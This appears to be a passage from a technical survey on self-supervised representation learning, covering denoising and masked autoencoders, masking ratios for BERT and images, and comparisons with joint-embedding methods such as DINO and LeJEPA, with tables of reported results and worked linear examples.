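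Diffusion models, which many image generators use, extend this idea by training one network to remove noise of many different strengths. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it gradually. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes them as denoising autoencoders with multiple noise levels. The researchers modified a diffusion model step by step until it was close to a classical denoising autoencoder, and concluded that diffusion models learn useful features mainly because of the denoising, not the diffusion process.

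*Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023) also reports that a version of its model trained with only 64 noise levels could not generate meaningful images, yet learned better features than other restricted versions.

### Edge detectors from noise

For linear regression, training with noise is equivalent to weight decay. Vincent and colleagues compared the two in an autoencoder with sigmoid code units.

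They used 12×12 patches of natural photographs from Olshausen's collection, which had been whitened, meaning filtered to even out the variance across directions. Each network had a linear decoder, started from random weights, and was trained on the squared error for 500,000 updates. A code of 200 units is overcomplete here, since a patch has 144 pixels. They then displayed each unit's weights as a small picture.

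| Code units | Constraint | Typical pictures of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | width only | small local blobs |
| 200 | none | no recognisable structure |
| 200 | weight decay, ten strengths from 0.0001 to 1 | some local blobs, never edges |
| 200 | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | edges with a position and an orientation |

The edge detectors resemble those that Olshausen and Field obtained with sparse coding. Vincent and colleagues tried several learning rates for the networks with weight decay, and got similar pictures with tied and untied weights. At low noise levels, edges did not appear, and the pictures looked like those of the network without any constraint.

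The whitening probably explains part of the contrast. The theory of weight decay for linear networks ranks directions by variance, but whitened patches have roughly the same variance in every direction, so the ranking barely distinguishes them. The same is true of a linear denoiser. To find edges, a network has to use more than variances and correlations.

Denoising gives a nonlinear network a reason to prefer directions along which the data are usually near zero and occasionally large, because it can remove far more noise there. Suppose the values along one direction follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest possible average squared error along that direction is 0.2. Along another direction, also with variance 1, the value is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16. Rounding the noisy value to the nearest of these three numbers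 reduces the error to about 0.015. Edges in photographs follow a similar pattern, which is also why sparse coding finds them. Without noise, a network can reconstruct both directions perfectly, so the error gives it no reason to prefer either.

The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The comparison is also based on how the pictures look and does not test whether edge detectors lead to a better classifier.

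### Stacks of denoising autoencoders

Vincent and colleagues built deep networks one layer at a time. They trained a denoising autoencoder on the inputs and kept its encoder. They then used that encoder to compute codes for the clean inputs, and trained a second denoising autoencoder to reconstruct those codes from corrupted versions. They trained a third layer the same way, then added a classifier on top and fine-tuned the whole network on the labels.

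They tested this on ten problems. Six used MNIST digits: the full set, a smaller set with 10,000 training examples, and four harder sets of the same size with rotated digits, added backgrounds or both. Three used artificial images of shapes, and the last used music clips. The corruption set a fraction of the inputs to zero, except on the music clips, where it added Gaussian noise. The table gives test error in percent for three-layer networks that differ only in their pretraining.

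| Problem | Plain autoencoders | Denoising autoencoders | Restricted Boltzmann machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full training set | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, 10,000 examples | 3.46 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 9.53 | 10.30 |
| Digits on random noise | 11.28 | 10.30 | 6.73 |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00 | 16.68 | 16.31 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93 | 43.76 | 47.39 |
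| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41 | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| Rectangles on photographs | 24.05 | 21.59 | 22.50 |
| Convex or concave shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 | 18.63 |
| Genre of music clips | 16.15 | 16.02 | 18.38 |

Denoising gave clearly lower errors than plain autoencoders on seven problems. The biggest gains were on digits in front of photographs, where much of the input is irrelevant to the label. On full MNIST, convex and concave shapes, and the music clips, the differences were within the margins of error. Restricted Boltzmann machines were much better on digits with random noise in the background. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to the independent pixel noise, which fits the assumptions built into those machines, so their hidden units don't encode it.

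Corrupting the input made overcomplete first layers usable. When Vincent and colleagues chose the layer size by validation error in their 2008 experiments, they mostly ended up with about 2,000 units for 784 pixels.

A further experiment shows that the clean target matters as well as the noise. Vincent and colleagues also trained plain autoencoders on noisy inputs, with each noisy input as its own target, so copying was again a perfect solution. On the three problems they tried, this sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt, while reconstructing the clean input from inputs with the same kind of noise gave significantly lower errors.

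The codes were also useful without fine-tuning. On rotated digits over photographs, a linear classifier had an error of 63.53% on the raw pixels and 42.07% on the third-layer code. The error of a classifier with curved boundaries fell from 55.18% to 39.07%, lower than the fine-tuned network's 43.76%. This classifier gained more from the code here than on ordinary MNIST, probably because the pixels were a much worse starting point.

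### Why layer-by-layer pretraining is now history

Without pretraining, Vincent and colleagues could not train a network with three hidden layers on the rotated digits over photographs. Its error stayed above 89%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits. Pretraining was valuable at that time partly because it made deep networks trainable. Bengio and colleagues say in their deep-learning textbook that layer-by-layer pretraining played a key role in the revival of deep networks.

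Better ways to train on labels directly removed much of that advantage. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) counted mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test digits in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*. A network with 2,000 hidden units made 164 after pretraining with a plain autoencoder and 145 after pretraining with a denoising one. Their best pretrained network, which also had noise in its code and during fine-tuning, made 99. A network with two layers of 1,200 ReLU units, trained only on the labels, made 154 without noise and 85 with Gaussian noise added to its hidden activations. The networks differ in size and type, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but by 2014 a network trained only on the 60,000 labelled digits could make fewer mistakes than their best pretrained one.

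The *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Nobel Committee for Physics, 2024) describes the same change for restricted Boltzmann machines. Pretraining with them was a milestone, and other methods later reached the same performance.

Training each layer separately also has a drawback, because the second layer learns to denoise the first layer's code and cannot recover anything the first layer has discarded. The first layer, in turn, gets no training signal about what would have been worth keeping. Vincent and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted a generic method that worked at any level, but they expected that there were better ways to use denoising and suggested training deep denoising autoencoders. The masked autoencoders of He and colleagues are such networks, with all the layers trained together and the error always measured against the original image.

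## Which kinds of corruption work, and how much is needed?

Masked autoencoders hide parts of the input instead of adding noise to all of it. The network cannot copy a hidden value, so it has to predict it from the visible ones. Steck showed that in a linear autoencoder, hiding inputs only partly prevents copying, because the usual loss also rewards the network for reproducing the values that stayed visible.

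### Dropout in a linear autoencoder

Write B for the matrix that turns the input of a linear autoencoder into its output, so that Bⱼᵢ is the weight from input coordinate j to output coordinate i. Copying means B = I. During training, dropout sets each input coordinate to zero with probability p and keeps it with probability q = 1 − p. If we divide the kept values by q, the corrupted coordinate still equals xⱼ on average, with variance (p/q)xⱼ². This randomness adds (p/q)xⱼ²Bⱼᵢ² to the expected squared error of output i. Over a training set X with one row per example, the loss becomes

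‖X − XB‖² + Σⱼ Λⱼ Σᵢ Bⱼᵢ², with Λⱼ = (p/q)(XᵀX)ⱼⱼ.

Dropout therefore acts like the product penalty from the discussion of weight decay, except that coordinates with larger values get a stronger penalty. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the Λⱼ, the best weights are

B = I − (XᵀX + Λ)⁻¹Λ.

Suppose the input records which of two films a person has watched. Ten people have watched each film and eight have watched both, so XᵀX has 10 on its diagonal and 8 off it. With p = 0.5, both Λⱼ are 10, and the inverse of XᵀX + Λ has 20/336 on its diagonal and −8/336 off it. The best weights are therefore 1 − 200/336 = 0.405 from each film to itself and 80/336 = 0.238 from each film to the other. The same weights are best for the cloud in the plane, because its variances of 5 and covariance of 4 are in the same proportion.

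The network still predicts each film mainly from itself. Stronger dropout shrinks both weights, but the film's own weight stays larger, at 0.094 versus 0.072 with p = 0.9.

### Scoring only the missing values

Vincent and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2010 called emphasised denoising, which weights errors on corrupted coordinates more heavily in the loss than errors on untouched ones. With full emphasis, the loss includes only errors on the corrupted coordinates. Steck derived the solution for the linear case. If C is the inverse of XᵀX + Λ, the weight from item j to a different item i is −Cⱼᵢ/Cᵢᵢ, and the weight from an item to itself is zero.

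Of the ten people who watched one film, eight watched the other, so the best guess for a hidden film when the other is visible is 0.8. Steck then multiplies the trained weights by q, here 0.5, because no inputs are missing after training. This makes the weight from the other film 8/20 = 0.4.

In a recommender, the weight from a film to itself does no direct harm, because it multiplies zero when somebody has not watched the film. But the larger this weight is, the more ordinary dropout shrinks the film's weights from all the other films. For example, a self-weight of 0.405 reduces a weight of 0.4 from another film to 0.4 × (1 − 0.405) = 0.238. The shrinkage differs between films, so it distorts the ranking.

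Setting the self-weight to zero is also a choice. *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss* (2026) points out that when the loss puts full emphasis on hidden items, it never scores an item while that item is visible, so any self-weight is equally good. Steck's value of zero is the limit as the emphasis on visible items goes to zero.

Steck compared the penalties on two film-rating datasets and one song-play dataset, with codes of width 1,000. The test gives the model part of a person's history and scores how highly it ranks the rest, from 0 to 1.

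| Training | MovieLens | Netflix | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on encoder and decoder | 0.376 | 0.357 | 0.249 |
| Product penalty, equal for all items | 0.407 | 0.369 | 0.266 |
| Dropout penalty, scaled for each item | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.314 |
| Full emphasis | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.320 |

Weight decay performed by far the worst. Replacing it with the penalty that dropout induces gave most of the improvement. Full emphasis added a smaller gain, which on MovieLens barely exceeded the standard error of 0.002. A deep variational autoencoder from earlier work scored 0.426, 0.386 and 0.316, so the linear model with full emphasis beat it on two of the three collections.

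Emphasis still helped when the code was narrow. On Netflix, which has 17,769 films, models without a constraint on the self-weights began to predict less well than constrained models at a code width of only about 100. Full emphasis improved prediction, but it also pushed each film's encoder weights to be nearly perpendicular to its decoder weights. As a consequence, the encoder weights of similar films became nearly perpendicular to each other, so comparing them is a worse way to find similar films.

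### Hidden words

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same principle to text. BERT is a Transformer that reads the words on both sides of each position. If every word were visible, the first layer could store information about a word at a neighbouring position and the second layer could read it back, which would make reconstruction trivial.

BERT's training chooses 15% of the positions at random and scores the network only on those. A special marker replaces the word at 80% of the chosen positions, a random word replaces it at 10%, and the original word stays at the remaining 10%. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three because the marker never appears during fine-tuning, and they did not want the network to see real words only at positions where it was not scored.

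The mixture leaves a little room for copying. About 3% of all positions count in the loss but hold an ordinary word instead of the marker. Half of those words are correct and half are random, so a network that copied them would be right about half the time. Copying is useless at the 12% of positions that hold the marker.

### Hidden patches

The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues cuts a photograph into 196 patches and removes 147 of them, or 75%. The encoder processes only the 49 remaining patches. A small decoder receives their codes, along with a marker for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss covers only the removed patches. When He and colleagues scored all the patches instead, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and they say they chose their loss purely because of this result.

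The drop is small, perhaps because the visible patches would have made up only a quarter of the loss. Vincent and colleagues had noted that including uncorrupted coordinates in the loss uses up some of the network's capacity, and this may be the drop's only cause.

The share of hidden patches affected linear probes much more than fine-tuning. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% as the share increased to 75%, then fell at higher shares. Fine-tuned accuracy was good anywhere between 40% and 80%, and at every share tested it was above the 82.5% from training from scratch.

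The choice of which patches to mask also matters, as the next table shows. The block masks remove large connected regions, and the grid mask keeps one of every four patches in a regular pattern.

| Mask | Share hidden | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Blocks | 50% | 83.9% | 72.3% |
| Blocks | 75% | 82.8% | 63.9% |
| Grid | 75% | 84.0% | 66.0% |

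Every hidden patch in the grid has a visible neighbour, at least diagonally, so the network can fill in much of the image by extending nearby colours and textures. Blocks of the same total size remove whole regions and leave the network too little information to fill them in. Random patches seem to fall between the two.

He and colleagues also tried the BERT arrangement, where the encoder receives the markers, and linear-probe accuracy fell to 59.6%. Three quarters of this encoder's input is markers during training, but in use it gets complete images. BERT has the same mismatch, but with far fewer markers.

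### Why text needs less hiding than images

Vincent and colleagues give a reason for hiding more than one input coordinate at a time. If the coordinates come in identical pairs and the mask hides only one coordinate, the network can copy the missing value from the other coordinate in the pair and learn nothing about the rest of the data.

Neighbouring patches of a photograph are often similar. Suppose any one of a patch's four neighbours is enough to fill it in. If the mask hides 15% of the patches, at least one of those neighbours is visible more than 99.9% of the time. If it hides 75%, at least one is visible only about 68% of the time, and for the other 32% the network needs something better than a local guess.

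Kaiming He and colleagues describe language as dense in information, so that predicting even a few missing words takes a good deal of understanding. A network can often recover a missing image patch without recognising any object, so they masked 75% of the patches in each image, compared with 15% of tokens in BERT.

*Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (Dong, Wang and Kluger, 2025) analyses the trade-off in a linear model, treating each hidden coordinate as the target of a regression on the visible ones. If the mask hides a share p of the coordinates, each coordinate is a target in a share p of the examples. Hiding more therefore gives more training examples per target, but each example has less input to predict from. The best masking ratio is higher when the coordinates depend more strongly on each other. If they are independent, masking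 achieves almost nothing.

Their model also implies that masking helps only networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and that the best masking ratio depends on the size of the network. In their convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces, the best ratio was 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for networks with 8, 16 and 32 base channels. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) shows analytically for a linear masked autoencoder that the masking ratio and patch size together control whether the features capture short-range or long-range correlations in the image.

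Results outside ordinary photographs fit the idea that no masking ratio is best for all data. *WaveMAE* (2025) compared 60%, 75% and 90% on satellite images, and 75% gave the most consistent results across tasks. *ICHOR* (2026) compared 25%, 50% and 75% on maps of blood flow in the brain. The task was to distinguish healthy people from people with cognitive impairment and amyloid deposits. The area under the curve (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 76.7 at 25% masking, 78.9 at 50% and 71.9 at 75%. Reconstructions looked sharper as the ratio went up, even though 75% gave the lowest score.

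### The best ratio for text is still in dispute

*NeoBERT* (2025) uses a masking ratio of 20%, citing a 2023 finding that the best ratio is 20% for base-sized text models and 40% for large ones. This agrees with the linear model of Dong and colleagues, in which the best ratio also depends on size. However, in the small models of *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), raising the ratio from 15% to 40% brought no significant gain. Hiding a single word per text lowered the average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, by about 1%.

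*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) argues that the earlier comparisons measured learning speed as much as quality. Those studies trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and a model trained with more words hidden learns faster because it makes more predictions per text. Park and colleagues trained models of 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters past the point where test results stopped improving. This took one to five trillion tokens, with the most used for the lowest masking ratios. At every model size, GLUE scores fell as the ratio rose.

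For retrieval, where the model has to find the documents that answer a query, the order was the opposite, with 50% best at every size. In one comparison, hiding 6% of the words gave 89.5 on GLUE and hiding 30% gave 88.3. On the retrieval benchmark BEIR, 50% gave 45.0 and 30% gave 44.2. Park and colleagues roughly matched the higher score on each benchmark, with 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, by mixing texts with 5% and 50% hidden in each batch and giving each group its own output layer.

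I find their explanation convincing for classification, because getting more targets from each text would no longer be an advantage if text were unlimited. The size dependence in the earlier studies may then be due more to training budgets than to model size. But few people can afford to train on trillions of tokens, and at smaller budgets the faster ratio may still be better.

Dong and colleagues proposed drawing a new ratio at random for each input instead of fixing one. On ImageNet this gave 82.00%, against 81.97% for a fixed 75%, which is no real difference. On four language tests it beat fixed ratios of 15% and 40% in nearly every comparison, mostly by a few tenths of a point. Park and colleagues tried ratios spread evenly between 5% and 50% and got about the same scores as with a fixed 30%, so in their setting random ratios performed about as well as a fixed ratio near their average.

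### How many different masks

The ratio says how much of an input each mask hides. Training can also reuse one mask for each example or draw a new one every time. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, studied this in a model where all the coordinates share one weak signal and each has its own noise. If each example has K fixed masks that hide a share ρ of the coordinates, the number of examples needed before the network finds the signal grows by the factor

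1 + (1/K)(1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)

compared with fresh masks. The formula comes from a method of statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof, but simulations agree with the broader theory behind it. With half the coordinates hidden, a single fixed mask per example doubles the data requirement. With 75% hidden the factor is about 2.7, and with ten masks it falls to about 1.2.

Earlier work on language models found that fresh masks brought only modest gains over reused ones. Medina Moreira and colleagues point out that this comparison reused ten masks per text, which by the formula already removes nine tenths of the penalty. Their own small BERT experiment fits this. The average score over eight language tests was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks.

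For images, fresh masks clearly beat fixed ones in both a convolutional network and a Transformer when training used no random cropping or flipping. Cropping and flipping had obscured this effect, and adding them back improved the fixed masks a lot and narrowed the gap. When the crop changes, the same mask covers different content, so the prediction task changes even if the mask does not.

### The apparent conflict over Gaussian noise

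Vincent and colleagues got edge detectors by adding Gaussian noise. However, *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) proves that, with a linear encoder and decoder, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate does not help a classifier.

We can see why it holds from the cloud. If the code drops a direction with variance v, the error along it is v. If the code keeps the direction and shrinks it optimally, the error is vσ²/(v + σ²). Keeping it therefore saves

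v²/(v + σ²).

With σ² = 1, the saving is 8.1 along the diagonal of the cloud and 0.5 across it. With σ² = 9, it is 4.5 and 0.1. The saving always increases with v, so a narrow code keeps the same directions for any amount of noise. Noise changes only how much the decoder shrinks them, which can't help a linear classifier trained on the code, whatever its task.

Masking can change which directions an autoencoder learns. Suppose the cloud has a third coordinate, x₃, with variance 20 and no relation to the other two. With one code unit, principal component analysis keeps x₃, and so does a linear autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise. If the input is masked instead and the loss covers only hidden coordinates, a unit that stores x₃ does not reduce the loss, because x₃ does not help predict x₁ or x₂ and is hidden whenever the loss includes it. A unit along the diagonal can predict a hidden x₁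 from a visible x₂, which cuts the error from 5 to 1.8.

This result depends on scoring only the dropped coordinates. If the loss also covers the visible ones, the code unit goes back to encoding x₃ at every dropout rate, because x₃ has a large variance and reconstructing it greatly reduces the loss.

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a general version of this for many coordinates. When the noise is suitably uneven across coordinates, the masked linear autoencoder finds the shared signal once the number of examples is a large enough multiple of the number of coordinates, while principal component analysis misses it at any fixed multiple. In their theory, masking has no advantage when all coordinates are equally noisy, so the benefit depends on the data having high-variance coordinates that don't help predict the others.

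Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how masking affects linear codes on real images. They hid 0 to 99% of the pixels, singly or in patches of 2×2 or 4×4, and calculated how well a linear predictor could recover the labels from the code. On a set of Arabic digits without backgrounds, where a plain reconstruction code already predicted the labels well, hiding patches larger than one pixel made the predictions worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, masking helped, especially when the code was narrow. The best patch size differed between data sets. Their loss covered all the pixels, so the calculation does not show how well a masked autoencoder would do on the same images if its loss covered only the hidden ones.

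The theorem about Gaussian noise does not carry over to nonlinear networks. Training can favor edges in a nonlinear network for a reason that does not apply to a linear one, as the two-direction example with equal variances showed. In the digit experiments of Rifai and colleagues, pretraining with Gaussian noise also lowered the classification error. Balestriero and LeCun overstate the theorem in their abstract, where they call Gaussian noise provably unhelpful without mentioning linearity.

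For a linear model, their formulas let a researcher compute, without any labels, whether a type of corruption changes the code at all, and discard it if it doesn't. Finding out whether the change is an improvement still requires testing the code on the task.

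## Why can features that reconstruct well still be poor for recognition?

An autoencoder that cannot copy its input discards the information whose loss increases reconstruction error least, but a later task may need that information. In the cloud, the width-1 code with the lowest error cannot be used to tell which side of the diagonal a point lies on.

Masking does not help with that task. Medina Moreira and colleagues show that masked training rewards a linear code unit with weights r in proportion to rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r, where Σ is the covariance matrix and diag Σ is its diagonal, so only correlations between different coordinates count. This reward is 4 along the cloud's diagonal and −4 perpendicular to it, so a masked autoencoder of width 1 also keeps the diagonal direction.

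### Variance and labels in photographs

Low-variance directions in real images can be more useful for classification than high-variance ones. Balestriero and LeCun tested this on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They computed the principal components of the images, projected every training and test image onto some of these directions, and trained a convolutional network to classify the projected images. The network classified 45% of the test images correctly using the high-variance directions that hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using low-variance directions that hold only 20%.

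The comparison matches the two sets by share of variance rather than number of directions. In photographs, a few directions, such as overall brightness and broad changes of light and dark, hold most of the variance, so the low-variance set probably contained far more directions. The result shows that variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs, but it does not show that a single low-variance direction is more useful than a single high-variance one.

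They also derived a measure of how well reconstruction and classification agree. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the label structure that a linear code keeps when it consists of the first k principal components. For the cloud and the side-of-the-diagonal label, it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. On seven data sets, the results depended on the kind of image:

- For images without backgrounds, agreement was high even when k was only 20% of the input dimension.
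- It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with 10 classes instead of 100.
- For TinyImageNet it rose only in proportion to k, so a linear code had to be as wide as the input to keep everything.

Much of the early evidence for autoencoders came from MNIST digits, which have no background and are therefore an unusually favourable test for reconstruction.

### Useful directions come late in training

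A wide code has room for the low-variance directions, but training may take a long time to reach them. Take a linear autoencoder with tied weights and one code unit for each principal direction of the cloud. If p is the factor by which the network multiplies positions along a direction with variance v, gradient descent with small steps changes it at the rate

dp/dt = 8v·p(1 − p).

If both factors start at 0.01, the one along the diagonal grows nine times as fast. When it reaches 0.99, the factor across the diagonal is only 0.027. By then the reconstruction error has fallen from 9.8 to 0.95, so the training curve looks as if learning is nearly complete.

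At that point the code does contain the side of the diagonal, but the unit that encodes it has less than 1/300 of the variance of the other unit. A linear probe trained with few labels, or with weight decay, would mostly make little use of it.

Balestriero and LeCun saw the same order in deep autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected. They projected the reconstructions onto the principal components of the data at successive stages of training. The network reproduced the high-variance directions first, and the directions most useful for recognition only much later. The variance of natural images falls off roughly exponentially across the components, so the delay is much greater than in the cloud.

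This may explain why masked autoencoders still improve after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, long after their reconstructions look good. It also means that early stopping, which may have kept the first overcomplete autoencoders from copying, makes features learned from photographs worse for recognition, because it cuts off the part of training that helps recognition most.

### Equal reconstruction error, different accuracy

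Balestriero and LeCun argue that reconstruction error does not determine how useful the code is. They trained pairs of identical autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other was also trained to predict the labels through a linear classifier on its code. In the pair they show in detail, both networks had the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but the first reached about 50% classification accuracy and the second almost 90%. The gap remained when they used a nonlinear probe.

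The experiment shows that a code can be much better for recognition without reconstructing any worse, though not that unlabelled training could have found such a code, because the better autoencoder had seen labels. The directions needed for recognition hold little of the pixel variance, so a wide code can include them along with everything else. In a narrow code, including them would leave less room for the directions that reconstruction needs.

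Balestriero and LeCun conclude that a large enough autoencoder can learn features useful for recognition, and will do so by the end of training. On this view, reconstruction's problems are the lack of guidance and the long training time, and the training time matters less to a laboratory with a very large computing budget.

### Making codes agree instead

Joint-embedding methods train the encoder to produce similar codes for two altered versions of an image, such as two crops with different colours. The encoder can then discard whatever the alterations change.

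This objective also has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same code and the two codes agree perfectly. Like copying under a reconstruction objective, this achieves a perfect score, but it discards all information about the input instead of keeping it all. In a partial version of this failure, called dimensional collapse, the codes fill only a few of their available dimensions. A constant code would fail at reconstruction because the decoder could produce only one output.

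Joint-embedding methods therefore need a constraint too. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) rules out a constant code by requiring that, over all the altered images, the code's units be uncorrelated and each have an average square of 1.

In the cloud, the choice of alterations decides what a joint-embedding code keeps. Suppose the alterations add noise with variance θ along a direction in which the data have variance v. Once the code is scaled to variance 1, the average squared difference between the codes of two versions of a point is 2θ/(v + θ). The data have variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. If the noise has variance 9 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, this average is 1 along the diagonal and 0.67 across it, so a joint-embedding code of width 1 keeps the position across the diagonal, where the average is smaller. A linear denoising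 autoencoder of the same width, trained with the same noise, keeps the position along the diagonal. Keeping a direction reduces its error by v²/(v + θ), which is 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.67 across it.

If the label is the side of the diagonal, the joint-embedding code is perfect and the autoencoder's code is useless. If the label is the position along the diagonal, the reverse is true, because the joint-embedding encoder has learned from the alterations to ignore that position. The joint-embedding code drops the position once the alterations add noise along the diagonal with a variance above 4.5. The autoencoder's code drops it only when that variance exceeds 112.5, more than twelve times the variance of the data.

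### When each method needs less help

Van Assel and colleagues solved this problem for linear models with any number of directions. In their model, some directions carry the relevant structure and the others contain only irrelevant variation. The alterations add general noise, plus α times noise with the same shape as the irrelevant variation. Each method discards the irrelevant directions only if α is above its own minimum, so the method with the lower minimum is better.

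If vᵢ is the variance of a relevant direction and θᵢ the general noise along it, the dividing line is

minᵢ [vᵢ²/(vᵢ + θᵢ)] / minᵢ [vᵢ/(vᵢ + θᵢ)].

If every irrelevant direction has a variance below this value, reconstruction can work with less suitable alterations than joint embedding can. If every irrelevant direction has a variance above it, the reverse is true. When there is only one relevant direction, this value is that direction's variance. Reconstruction then has the advantage when the relevant direction varies more than all the irrelevant ones, and joint embedding has the advantage when it varies less than all of them.

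In the same model, a supervised learner with enough examples can make up for badly chosen alterations, because each label appears with many different versions of the irrelevant variation. Without labels, neither method can do this, even with unlimited data.

Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on deep networks using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images corrupted to different degrees. They compared a masked autoencoder with DINO and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods that train a network to match the output of a second network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent at the mildest and strongest corruption, and the average relative drop between them.

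| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

The masked autoencoder lost more than twice as much as BYOL or DINO, as the theory predicts for strong irrelevant variation. The match with the theory is loose, though, because pixelation and blur also destroy relevant detail, whereas the linear model leaves the relevant directions untouched. The comparison with DINO is cleaner than the one with BYOL, because DINO and the masked autoencoder both used Transformers, while BYOL used a convolutional network.

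### Preventing collapse with fewer tricks

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Some methods push the codes of different images apart, others force the units of the code to be uncorrelated, and others use a slowly changing teacher network, as DINO and BYOL do. These methods tend to be sensitive to their settings.

LeJEPA replaces the safeguards with one penalty. It projects the codes of a batch of images onto random directions and penalises any difference between the distribution of values along each direction and a standard bell curve. A constant code has no spread, so it gets a high penalty. The target gives the code equal variance in every direction. This choice rests on a proof that, for any code with unequal variances, there is some task on which a regularised linear probe does worse than it would with equal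 variances. With a frozen encoder, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the penalty is weaker in practice than in theory. They built batches of 256 codes of 64 units each, confined the codes to 32 dimensions, and adjusted them to lower the penalty. The test behind the penalty accepted 90% of these half-collapsed batches as properly spread. More random directions did not help, but larger batches did.

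They also object to the bell-shaped target. The proof concerns the worst possible task, and natural tasks may benefit from unequal variances. The agreement term also gives shorter codes to ambiguous images, whereas the target makes a code's length independent of its direction. Their replacement drops the independence requirement and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points over VISReg, a LeJEPA variant.

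### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction avoids these problems because its target is the image itself, which cannot collapse. It also depends less on choosing good alterations. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, compared masks for networks that predict either the hidden pixels or a second encoder's codes for the hidden regions. Across masks, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by 7 points for pixel prediction and by 25 points for code prediction. With code prediction, hiding large blocks gave 64.3% and hiding scattered patches gave 40.8%.

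Much of this sensitivity arises because the encoder that supplies the target codes changes during training. If nearby colours and textures are enough to fill in a hidden region, the two encoders can settle on codes that contain little else. When Xie and Alanwar kept the target encoder fixed, the gap between block masks and random masks shrank from 19 points to 1.5.

Fine-tuning also recovers much of what reconstruction appears to lose, as it did in He and colleagues' experiments. But this helps little if someone has few labels or wants to use one frozen encoder for many tasks.

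Joint-embedding methods have usually produced better frozen features for recognition, but many comparisons also differ in data, network size and training time. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) kept these fixed and trained every method for 80,000 updates on the same collection of videos. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, had the strongest overall results. The original masked autoencoder trained for about 500,000 updates, so the short schedule may have put reconstruction at a disadvantage, because its useful features appear late in training. Adding a masked video autoencoder to DINOv2 improved image classification and segmentation but worsened tracking and the estimation of camera position.

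### What counts as irrelevant depends on the task

Reconstructing a photograph requires encoding its background, which is mostly a distraction when the task is to name the object in front of it. Reconstruction should therefore do better on tasks where the background is part of the answer, such as estimating how far away each pixel is.

Yang, Li and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025) tested this with Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained on two billion web images. They gave it a deeper decoder than the original masked autoencoder's and hid larger blocks of patches. The table compares a frozen Pixio encoder with 631 million weights to a frozen 841-million-weight encoder from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

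| Task | Measure | Pixio | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in indoor scenes | error, lower is better | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Depth in street scenes | error, lower is better | 2.210 | 2.386 |
| Segmentation of everyday scenes | score, higher is better | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Segmentation of satellite images | score, higher is better | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Robot control | score, higher is better | 78.4 | 75.3 |

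Pixio scored lower than DINOv3 on ImageNet classification with a linear probe, though fine-tuning only the last encoder block narrowed the gap considerably. Part of the gap may come from the training data. About 10% of DINOv3's training examples were ImageNet images, repeated many times, while Pixio's data did not deliberately include any. When Yang and colleagues trained their own method on ImageNet alone instead of the web images, a nearest-neighbour classifier on its codes reached 77.2% rather than 59.5%, but the depth error rose from 0.321 to 0.395.

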